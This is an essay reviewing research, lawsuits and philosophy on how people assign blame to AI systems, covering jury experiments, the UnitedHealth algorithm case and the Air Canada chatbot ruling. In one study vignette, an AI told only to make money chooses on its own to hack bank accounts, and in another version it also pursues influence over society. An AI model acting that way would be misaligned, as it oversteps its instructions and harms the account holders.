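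Mara and colleagues nevertheless think that mind perception has an indirect effect on blame. People who saw more of a mind in the app also thought it was more responsible for its actions (0.37), and people who thought it was more responsible blamed it more (0.30). If this were the only link between mind and blame, their correlation should be about 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.11, but it was 0.01. Either something else cancels out the indirect effect or there is little effect to explain.

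When participants explained whom they blamed, they mostly mentioned what someone should or could have done to prevent the poisoning. What an agent could have done depends on its capacities, and what it should have done may depend on its role. Others blamed everyone who had contributed, which again suggests causal blame.

The mock jurors' answers also provide little support for a link between blame and mind perception. How much fault they assigned to the AI correlated at only 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems the jurors used in daily life, and a juror might well think a rogue agent in a story has more of a mind than a chatbot that helps with emails.

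### Machines that choose

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied autonomy more strongly than Lima and colleagues had. They told about 160 British and American participants that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a user had ordered the hacking. In another, the user had asked the AI only to make money quickly, and the AI had chosen hacking as the best way. In a third, the AI had also chosen the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence over society.

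Participants rated the AI's blame at about 47 out of 100 when it followed orders, and at about 74 when it chose the method. Choosing the goal as well made no further difference (73). The user's blame fell from 87 to about 50 when the user hadn't asked for a crime.

This supports the suspicion that Lima and colleagues couldn't test, but not conclusively, because the stories changed more than the AI's freedom. When the AI chose the method, it was also the only agent that had decided to break the law, so participants may have been responding to an apparent bad intention. In an earlier experiment with 50 people, 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm. Carro and Lagnado also had a category for an agent's role when they sorted explanations, but they don't list role among the main reasons in that experiment.

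They then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the order and a human did the hacking. Participants gave the obedient human about 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for the obedient AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse. Participants still blamed the human more when both were free to choose the method (94 against 74).

On this evidence, many people seem to hold a loose version of the property view. They blame a machine more if it appears to have chosen what it did, but they don't require it to be able to feel anything. The mushroom app fits this pattern poorly, since it only labelled photographs and people still blamed it a good deal. A defender of the social view could also say that our practice of blame excuses those who have no choice, and that people now excuse machines for the same reason.

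The results also depend on whom the machine shares the blame with. In every version of Taylor's story, the system received less blame on average than its developer or its user. But when Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about decisions that a human and an AI had made together, the respondents tended to hold the AI more responsible.

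## The insurer's algorithm and the airline's chatbot, and whether people escape blame

A common practical objection to blaming machines, which Véliz raised, is that it lets their makers and users escape blame, so companies would have a motive to encourage it. Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger can outweigh the reason to blame a machine. The objection's strength depends on whether people who blame a machine blame its makers and users less.

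### The insurer's algorithm

In the spring of 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that Lokken's family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in federal court in Minnesota.

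The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. In the two sides' joint filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the families allege that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow these estimates precisely, although under its contracts only doctors decide what care is medically necessary. UnitedHealth replies that doctors, not AI, decided to refuse coverage.

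The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that it is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients lost their coverage, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. We can infer little from this about the other 9,980, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, a company that loses nine out of ten appeals has good reason to check the refusals that nobody challenged.

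The case is a long way from trial. In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving two about breach of contract and good faith. On 9 March 2026 a judge largely sided with the families over which documents the company must produce, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the magistrate judge, Elkins, gave the families until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court told both sides to propose extending other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026)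 and pointed out that the court had not certified a class.

The court said that the remaining question in this lawsuit is whether the insurer kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The families therefore want to show that the algorithm, nH Predict, did most of the deciding, and UnitedHealth wants to show that the algorithm did none. Neither side is trying to blame the algorithm. The larger its part in the decisions, the worse the company looks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

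UnitedHealth's defence could still shift blame onto its doctors. According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the doctors who signed the refusals may have had little choice. Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they hardly control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

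### The airline's chatbot

Air Canada came closer to blaming the machine. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died, and a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Airline staff later told him he couldn't. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation* explains that he claimed the $880 difference, and that the airline answered that he hadn't followed the proper procedure.

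The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), the tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what he read there. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal also found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

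The claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is the tribunal's interpretation of an argument that Air Canada never properly explained, though people often retell the case as one in which a company blamed its chatbot. Taken at face value, the argument would also have excused the airline if a human clerk had misled Moffatt. Courts usually reject it for human clerks, because employers are generally liable for mistakes that employees make at work. Air Canada would probably have had to pay even if the chatbot had been as much of an agent as a clerk, so the tribunal didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can be responsible for anything.

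### Whether there is only so much blame

Moffatt could recover his money only once, so if the chatbot had somehow paid him, the airline wouldn't have had to. Blame doesn't obviously work this way. If two people steal a car together, neither is only half as guilty as someone who steals one alone. But people may treat blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, in which case they will blame everyone else less when they blame a machine.

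Meier and colleagues ran three studies, with 628 participants altogether, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the last study, blaming either one reduced blame for the other.

Such a reduction isn't always unfair. Suppose a self-driving car hits a car with a human driver. If we learn that the self-driving car ran a red light, we should blame the human driver less. But if it did so because its manufacturer hadn't tested it properly, then the more the car was at fault, the more the manufacturer has to answer for. Evidence that people trade off blame between two independent agents therefore doesn't show that they trade it off between a machine and its maker.

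### Jurors who can no longer blame the machine

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In one story, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the text leaked. Three jurors began with identical figures but revised them in different ways:

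| | Victim (author) | Deployer | User (editor) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and scaled up their shares in proportion, so the deployer's 40% became 40 × 100/85, or about 47%. Juror C blamed the author and the editor much more than before, and the deployer less.

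Nguyen and colleagues use the first two responses as benchmarks and call any extra blame for the victim or the user "leakage". Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the cases. Compared with Juror A's approach, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Compared with Juror B's approach, a less demanding benchmark, blame leaked in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The second comparison excludes two cases in which a juror had given the AI all the fault, since there were no other shares to scale up.

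Leakage can cost victims money. Suppose the author lost $100,000. Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, so with Juror C's revised figures the author would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing.

If the public stopped blaming machines, some of the blame would probably go to companies, but some would go to users and victims. These results should worry people who hope that companies would be blamed instead. Juror C even blamed the deployer less once blaming the AI was no longer an option.

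The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. Employers answer for employees in roughly this way, but Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to extending the idea to AI. The assumption seems wrong for two of their four stories, one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and one about a weight-loss plan. They wrote both so that the deployer played no part in causing the harm, and a juror who moves the AI's share to the user in either one may be right.

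Jurors also blamed the AI much less often in those two stories (15.6% and 9.5%) than in the two where the deployer had contributed to the harm (39.6% and 37.1%). So they blamed the machine more often where there was also a company to blame. We can't tell whether one led to the other, because the stories differ in other ways. In one of them, for example, the AI deleted the victim's files.

In any case, the experiment can't show whether people treat blame as limited, because the jurors had to make their shares total 100%.

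Courts already have ways to stop a company from benefiting when a jury blames someone who works for it. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the 60% threshold at which a defendant can become liable for the other defendants' shares. If courts treated AI systems like employees, the company would not benefit however much jurors blamed the AI.

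Nguyen and colleagues propose a different rule for AI cases, joint and several liability. If a deployer and a user had both been careless, the victim could collect the full compensation from either. The victim would then lose no compensation when blame shifted from the AI to a user who couldn't pay. The rule wouldn't help in the 23 cases where blame shifted only to the victim.

Such a rule might lead jurors to invent fault for rich companies so that victims get paid. To test this, the researchers taught some jurors either this rule or another under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payments, and showed them how their figures would affect those payments. These jurors then moved their figures across the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only ordinary rules. But those who did tended to give new arguments about the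 facts and never mentioned the money.

### Rating blame freely

Joo tested whether a machine that seems more human protects the company behind it from blame. In one experiment, 101 participants read about a video service that showed violent clips to a small child, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the team that managed it, the programmer, the company and the government. Those who read about Tony, the AI that plays the guitar, gave the company 23%, while those who read about an unnamed AI gave it 29%.

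That is only weak evidence of scapegoating. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the experiment with Tay, the AI that likes coffee, participants rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7, so blaming one more didn't require blaming another less. Tay's human traits increased blame of the AI but didn't reduce blame of the company, whose average rating rose from 5.63 to 6.04. The programmer's rose from 5.78 to 6.13. Neither rise is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the company runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so any reduction in its blame was probably very small.

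The way people had to answer could account for much of the difference between Joo's experiments. In the Tay experiment, people blamed the company more, but if we convert the average ratings into shares of the total, the company's share falls slightly, from 30.0% to 29.6%, because blame of the AI rose by a larger proportion. A researcher who had collected only percentages might have concluded that blaming Tay reduced blame of the company.

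Joo took the method of dividing responsibility partly from *Distributing blame among multiple entities when autonomous technologies cause harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2025). The method is more suitable for a court dividing damages than for finding out whether people who are angry with a machine become less angry with its maker. Joo advises caution about her own results because an earlier study by Dong and Bocian also got different patterns from fixed shares and free ratings. She notes that even when the AI seemed human, participants blamed it less than they blamed the company.

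Lima and colleagues used free ratings in their stories about Taylor, and found that people who blamed the AI system more also tended to blame its developer more. We would expect the opposite if blaming the machine let the developer off. But some people give everyone harsher ratings, and this could hide a trade-off each person makes between blaming the system and blaming the developer. Suppose that having a machine to blame lowers a harsh participant's rating of the developer from 6 to 5, and a lenient participant's from 3 to 2. The harsh participant still blames the developer more, even though both participants blame it less than they would have without the machine.

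The Tay experiment largely avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to read about Tay or not, so harsh participants should have been about equally common in both groups. This makes it better evidence than the correlation that people can blame a machine more without blaming its maker less. But the experiment was small, with 163 people, and it raised blame of the AI by only about two-thirds of a point. People might blame the maker less if they thought the machine was fully responsible.

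### Handing the task to a machine

The objection is partly about what happens to people who use machines, and an experiment with real money gives it some support. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022) had 149 participants at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine if someone else received extra money. In one group the delegate was another participant, and in the other it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room.

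The person whose money was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to four euros, and set an amount in advance for each possible outcome. These are the average adjustments, converted to euros:

| Outcome | Own answers | Human delegate | Own answers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +2.03 | +2.09 | +2.38 | +2.70 |
| Failure | +0.73 | +0.83 | +0.85 | +1.30 |

The two left-hand columns show the group that could delegate to a human, and the two right-hand columns show the group that could delegate to the algorithm. On average, people received a small bonus even when they failed. Those who failed after delegating to the algorithm got 0.45 euros more than those who failed by themselves (p = 0.041), while delegating to a human made almost no difference (p = 0.559).

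Feier and colleagues conclude that people may avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. That may be true, but they found a significant difference in one group and not in the other, which doesn't show that the groups differ from each other, and they don't report a test of that. People also seem to have been slightly more generous when the algorithm succeeded, although this could be due to chance. Perhaps they approved of using the algorithm whatever the result.

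The experiment doesn't show that the blame moved to the algorithm, because nobody could punish or reward it. The participants may instead have thought there was less to blame anyone for. People also didn't seem to be using the algorithm to avoid blame. They delegated to it 56% of the time and to a human 46% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and those who expected to have made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate.

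The participants who delegated also had nothing to gain if the algorithm failed. An insurer saves money when an algorithm recommends a shorter stay, and people might be much less forgiving if they knew this. But a company that knew about the leniency could deliberately exploit it, so Feier and colleagues think laws should hold companies liable for the harm their machines cause.

### What public blame can reveal

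*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), an opinion article by two business-school researchers, opens with the UnitedHealth case. Killoran and Park hold that AI systems can't be responsible for anything, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to repair what one has done. They agree that blaming a machine can protect the executives and engineers whose decisions shaped it. But they think dismissing such blame as scapegoating wastes information, and they would instead treat it as a sign of where things went wrong.

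They describe three kinds of complaint. People who say "I don't know how it works" blame a machine out of ignorance, which suggests its makers or users haven't explained it well enough. People who say "I was ignored" complain that they have less control, which suggests an institution has given the machine too much authority. People who say "the system put lives at risk" condemn the machine, which suggests it has crossed a moral line and a technical repair may not be enough.

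Suppose a patient's daughter says that the algorithm threw her father out of the nursing home and nobody would listen to her. UnitedHealth would say that she is wrong about who made the decision. Whichever of them is right, her complaint gives an investigator good reason to ask how often doctors departed from the algorithm's estimate and what happened to them if they did. Those questions shift attention from the algorithm to the people in charge of it.

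The daughter's anger could be informative even if the machine doesn't deserve the blame, just as a patient's pain can help a doctor even when it comes from a different part of the body than the patient thinks. Killoran and Park can therefore hold the property view and still find a use for the public's reactions. They recommend how institutions should respond to people who blame machines, without recommending that anyone do so.

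Blame of machines isn't always a useful signal, because it doesn't always change when something goes wrong. The sexist reason for rejecting Taylor raised blame of the hiring system's developer but not of the system, so a regulator who looked only at blame of the machine would have missed the discrimination. Blame can also change when the failure is the same, as when Joo's participants blamed an AI more if it had a name and a dog.

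Killoran and Park could answer that they study what people say rather than how many points of blame they assign. People's statements are a better source, but they depend on people complaining. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, most of those with a grievance may never say anything an investigator could read. Some may not know that an algorithm was involved in their case. The article also does not test whether the three kinds of complaint correspond to the failures it links them with, and it leaves connecting them with legal outcomes to later research.

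### Who is doing the blaming

Wasserziehr is less hopeful about talk of this kind. He thinks that when we treat AI as a moral agent, we forget that people with their own, often commercial, interests built it as a tool. He also objects to much of the ordinary vocabulary, including "hallucinating" for a chatbot that makes things up, and "companion" and "assistant" for products. He argues that creators can dodge responsibility more easily when their products seem more human.

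Joo's experiments support the first half of this argument, since an AI with human traits did attract more blame. They support the second half only weakly, because the company lost blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total. But the experiments may underestimate the danger, because every participant saw the company listed and had to say how much to blame it. Someone who reads a headline about a rogue chatbot gets no such reminder and may never think about the company. To test Wasserziehr's claim, researchers could show people a news story that blames the AI, ask them an open question about who should answer for the harm, and count how many mention the company.

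Killoran and Park share more of his worry than their title suggests. They warn that "autonomous decision-making" can become a defence, and that institutions may hide the human judgement behind a decision by saying the algorithm made it. They differ from him mainly over how to respond when members of the public blame a machine. He wants to correct these people, while Killoran and Park want to find out what they are upset about. A regulator can do both, by telling the daughter that the algorithm isn't a moral agent and then investigating her complaint.

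Who blames the machine also matters. In December 2020, only seven of the more than 1,300 resident doctors at Stanford's medical centre were on the list for the first doses of the Covid vaccine, although some administrators and people working from home were on it. Joo describes how the leadership apologised and attributed the mistake to a "very complex algorithm", while protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Both groups blamed the algorithm, but the leaders were offering an excuse, while the doctors were demanding that the leaders do something about it.

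## The human, the company and the robot in one story, and what public attitudes can contribute

In most of the experiments so far, the story included developers and users as well as the machine, so people had to judge all of them at once. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, instead put a human, a company or a robot in the same position and compared how people judged each.

### Jarvis and the potato fields

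Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertiliser that increases the yield but pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In some versions, a dry season leaves the groundwater severely polluted and many local people become seriously ill. In others, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody's health suffers.

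Stuart and Kneer recruited people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each of the 513 who passed their checks read one of the twelve versions. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how much they agreed that Jarvis knew the action would harm the groundwater and that Jarvis wanted to pollute it.

The table shows how much each feature of the story affected the ratings, measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the proportion of their variation that a feature explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other features.

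| Feature of the story | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Whether illness mattered differently for different agents | 0.025 | 0.040 |

In an early draft, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. In fact, participants blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less, especially when people fell ill, but thought its action was just as wrong.

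Knowledge had by far the largest effect, and participants blamed even the robot more when it knew. The ratings in the stories about Taylor might have expressed only causal blame, but causal blame shouldn't depend on knowledge, so this result suggests that participants meant something more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some participants may have thought of the robot that "knew" as a machine that had the right information and handled it badly. Similarly, a smoke alarm that detects smoke and stays silent is faulty in a way that a silent alarm in a smoke-free room isn't, and we can say so without resenting either.

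The result for the company is also hard to interpret. It could mean that people will blame something that has no mind of its own. But a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd. sounds like a small business, and many readers may have pictured the owner.

Stuart and Kneer were most surprised by what they call the inverse outcome effect, in which participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people want a human to answer for the harm, so they play down what the robot knew and what it deserves. They add that a machine that learned from people's blame might learn the wrong lesson, because people would blame it less when it did more harm.

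People usually blame a careless driver more if he hits someone. Similarly, when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, participants blamed the human and the company more if illness followed, but they didn't blame the robot more. The statistics support that contrast well (p < 0.001). The evidence that illness lowered blame of the robot is weaker, because the drop was barely significant when it knew (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). In the stories about Taylor, blame of the AI system rose when she died, even though participants could also blame the hospital and the developer as much as they liked. So the effect may be specific to Jarvis.

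### Whether people meant that the robot knew

Participants agreed that the robot knew about the pollution when the story said "Jarvis knows this," but that question partly tests whether they had read the story. Their answers about whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater should reveal more, because the story left that open. On average, participants disagreed that Jarvis wanted to, whether Jarvis was a robot, a company or a human, so they treated the three alike mostly in denying that any of them had this desire.

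We take what Dennett calls the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, we say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes because that is easier than describing its software. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people go from using this shortcut to thinking that the machine has a mind, and then to blaming it. On a moderate version of their theory, people would take back the claim that the machine has mental states if they thought about it, while on a strong version they mean it literally.

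To find out which is right, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again with four statements on one screen: Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, he "knew" it (in quotation marks), he had information that he would, and he was aware that he would. If people credit robots with knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should prefer "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" when Jarvis is a robot. They showed no such preference (p = 0.390), and Stuart and Kneer conclude that the strong version fits better.

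The test may not be sensitive enough to support that conclusion. Quotation marks around "knew" normally suggest that someone didn't really know, so participants should have objected to them when Jarvis was human. Yet the wording made little difference for any agent, and ratings of the plain and quoted statements correlated at 0.97. Many participants probably ignored the punctuation. They also didn't have to choose between the plain and quoted statements, so someone who thinks a robot knows things only in a manner of speaking could agree with all four. A more revealing question would be whether the robot really knew or only worked as if it did.

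The robot also had a man's name, and the questions called it "he". In Joo's experiments, giving an AI a name and a few human details made it seem to have more of a mind.

### The warning system that people called a tool

Jarvis makes decisions, but many AI systems only give advice. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as a car with priority approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The versions of the story differ in whether the assistant is active and whether the cars crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

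When there was a crash, an active assistant's average rating was 47 points higher than an inactive one's, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the driver avoided a crash, the active assistant's rating was 137 points higher and the driver's 43 points lower, which left the two about equal. Yet participants strongly agreed in every version that the assistant was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

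Longin and colleagues see a conflict here between how people judge AI and what they believe about it, but for the crash, the conflict is smaller than it looks. With the assistant inactive, the driver's average rating was 143 points above the assistant's. The driver's average can't have been more than 100, so the assistant's was at most 100 − 143 = −43. Adding the 47-point increase gives at most 4, which is almost exactly "neither agree nor disagree". So on average, people stopped firmly denying that the assistant was responsible for the crash, but they barely agreed that it was, if at all.

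In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI assistant with an ordinary device. Participants did not rate this device significantly more responsible when it was active, so the words "artificial intelligence" seem to have made people readier to hold the assistant responsible. It is less clear that the words also lowered the driver's rating, which still fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was active. The margins of error around that fall and the 28-point fall with the AI assistant overlap.

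These results count against the idea that people blame machines because they mistake them for people. Participants called the assistant a tool, and giving it a voice had no effect. But the results don't clearly support the social view either. Ratings of causal influence followed the same pattern as ratings of responsibility, so participants may have meant mainly that the assistant helped cause what happened.

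That would also explain why they gave it more credit than blame. Longin and colleagues compare this with the inverse outcome effect, but an assistant has done something useful if its warning prevents a crash, and it may have done nothing wrong if the driver crashes despite the warning.

### Rank and membership

If a machine's place in a group affects whom people blame, its rank should matter. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 volunteers play a game in which they guided aircraft past enemy fire with advice from an AI teammate. The volunteers held a two-star rank, and their teammate had one, two or three stars. The teammate appeared as either a human face with a voice or a silent machine. All the teammates made errors at the same rate. After each round, the volunteers rated from 1 to 7 how much their teammate was to blame for any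 problems.

Averaging Gall and Stanton's figures over the different kinds of mission gives these results:

| Teammate | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 2.93 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| Machine-like | 3.22 | 3.01 | 3.19 |

The volunteers blamed the human-like superior more than the human-like subordinate, although the superior's advice was no worse. Some explained that they had "expected more from 3-star agents". They were judging the machine by the standards of its position, which people did not do in their explanations about Taylor.

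The experiment is weak evidence. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate had been a leader or a follower, the answers were much the same for every rank, so they advise caution about any result that involves rank. If the result is real, a position alone wasn't enough, since the stars made no reliable difference for a teammate that looked like a machine. That fits Coeckelbergh's view, which bases blame on appearance, better than a view that bases it on roles.

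Group membership could also matter. People often judge a badly behaved member of their own group more harshly than a similar outsider, a finding about human groups that *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) describes as well established. *Good Robot, Bad Robot* reports experiments in which customers dealt with a robot or a human employee who followed or broke the norms of good service. When service failed, customers were angrier and more frustrated with the human, whom they saw as one of their own group, than with the robot, which they saw as an outsider.

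Tigard holds that our moral communities now contain artificial agents. These customers don't seem to have regarded the robot as a full member of theirs, and they were less angry with it. But a defender of the property view could reply that people may count robots as outsiders, and be less angry with them, because they think robots don't understand what they do. To test whether being an outsider itself reduces anger, an experiment would have to compare a robot on the participant's own team with an identical robot on another team.

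Group membership can also bias how people treat robots. In a 2025 article that reports no experiment of its own, Stedtler and Leventi cite research in which male participants liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. If such attitudes carry over into blame, people will blame some robots for being less obliging than they expect women to be.

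### What attitudes show if the property view is right

On the property view, most people could sincerely blame the robot Jarvis and still be mistaken. If most people in a survey called whales fish, we would learn how they use the word "fish", but nothing about whales.

Still, how people use words has some bearing on the property view, because its defenders usually claim to be describing blame as we know it. If people sincerely blamed things they believed had no mind, either ordinary blame would require less than Champagne or Véliz thinks, or people would be using the word in another sense. On De Mesel's reading of Strawson, surveys could help establish what "blameworthy" means, but someone would still have to examine the robot to find out whether it is blameworthy.

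Researchers often treat the public as mistaken when it blames robots. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) assumes that AIs can't yet make conscious moral decisions, and notes that people readily see them as worthy of blame. Stuart and Kneer likewise describe moving from the intentional stance to blame as an error. If people blame robots because they automatically see human qualities in them (anthropomorphism), their blame is poor evidence that robots deserve it.

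But an automatic response isn't necessarily wrong. We also see minds in other people automatically, and we are right to. To discredit the response, one has to show that people would have it whether or not there was a mind. There is some evidence of this for robots. According to *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, emotional information about a robot can make its actions seem more intentional. If an upsetting story makes a robot seem to have intentions, those apparent intentions don't justify being upset with it. This doesn't explain all the evidence, though, because Longin's participants divided responsibility even though they saw the warning system as only a tool.

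### Whose attitudes count

Surveys should be more relevant on the social view, because it treats people's attitudes as part of the practice that determines who can be blamed. Under Oimann and Tollon's formula, an agent is responsible whenever people typically hold it responsible, so a good enough survey would settle whether it is. Stuart and Kneer come close to this in their draft when they write that blameworthiness "is often decided in the court of public opinion". They also say that even mistaken blame could acquire moral and legal significance if it became widespread. The second claim is true, but Champagne's traveller is a reminder that the public can blame innocent people.

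So defenders of the social view need to say whose attitudes count. The experiments mostly measure the attitudes of people who are paid to answer surveys, often in the United States. Longin and colleagues note that culture can strongly affect how people see AI and hold it responsible. The attitudes that count might instead be those of the people who deal with a particular machine, such as the nurses and patients on a ward. They know more about it than survey participants do, but they may also have reasons to excuse it or make it a scapegoat.

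Counting only reflective attitudes, meaning those people would keep if they had thought carefully, isn't a simple solution. Stedtler and Leventi give the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he ought to return his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to his owner, because that fits everything he has learned about right and wrong, but he feels that it would be wrong. His unreflective sympathy is better than his principles, yet the people around him would blame him for acting on it.

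Huck needed better principles as well as more reflection. But if reflection counts only when it starts from good principles and accurate beliefs, the social view must rely on more than what people happen to think. To judge a machine, people would need accurate beliefs about what it can do. If nearly everyone stopped blaming Jarvis on learning that it understood nothing, the social view would imply that it was not to blame, as the property view does. The two views would differ about Jarvis only if well-informed people went on blaming it.

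People might also go on disagreeing. Gall and Stanton describe a study by Malle and colleagues in which 72% of participants felt comfortable making moral judgments about an AI agent that faced a military dilemma, but only 51% felt comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. The social view could let the majority decide, but it would be strange if the drone stopped being blameworthy because 2% of people changed their minds. It could say that the drone is blameworthy in some communities and not in others, but people who disagree may belong to the same community. It could also say that there isn't an answer yet, which seems the most sensible option for a new practice. When mobile phones first appeared, there was perhaps no fact about whether answering one at dinner was rude until people gradually settled it.

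The property view doesn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't imply that people will agree. But their disagreement can't show whether a drone has the right capacities, so defenders of the view need other evidence.

### Champagne's prediction

Several philosophical arguments about machines depend partly on claims about what people think or will think. Danaher's retribution gap arises only if people want someone punished when a robot does harm. Sparrow wrote that "we typically baulk at the idea" that machines could be morally responsible, and Stuart and Kneer treat this as a hunch that experiments can test. It describes the public poorly, since many participants gave Jarvis a good deal of blame, but Sparrow's argument about suffering doesn't depend on it.

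Champagne predicted that people may keep demanding real agency before they hold anything responsible. If that means people won't blame anything they think lacks agency, the evidence is mostly against him. People wanted some punishment even for machines they thought were hardly aware of what they had done, and they blamed the mushroom app even though they denied that it had a mind.

A weaker version of the prediction fits the evidence better. People may blame a machine less when they see less agency in it. In Lima and colleagues' experiment on punishment, whether the agent was a human or a machine had a large effect on how responsible people thought it was (a partial eta squared of 0.35). The equivalent figure for blame in the Jarvis experiment was only 0.038. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in many ways. But Stuart and Kneer told all their readers that the robot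 made its own decisions, and half of them that it knew about the pollution. Perhaps the difference between human and robot was smaller because the story described the robot as having much of the agency that people would otherwise have thought it lacked.

Champagne's claim was also about the future, which a single survey can't test. Researchers could ask new groups of people every year how much they blame Jarvis and whether they think such a robot really understands what it does. If blame and belief in the robot's understanding rose together, Champagne would be right that people still required agency for blame, even if he thought they were wrong to see it in a robot. If blame rose while belief in its understanding stayed low, his prediction would have failed.

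### What a story and a scale can measure

Stuart and Kneer asked participants to rate only Jarvis, so nobody could blame Shill & Co. for putting a robot in charge of the fertiliser. *The Double Standard of Ownership* warns that people who see harm look for someone to blame, and if a survey offers only one target, they may blame that one. Some of the blame participants gave Jarvis may have been meant for the company.

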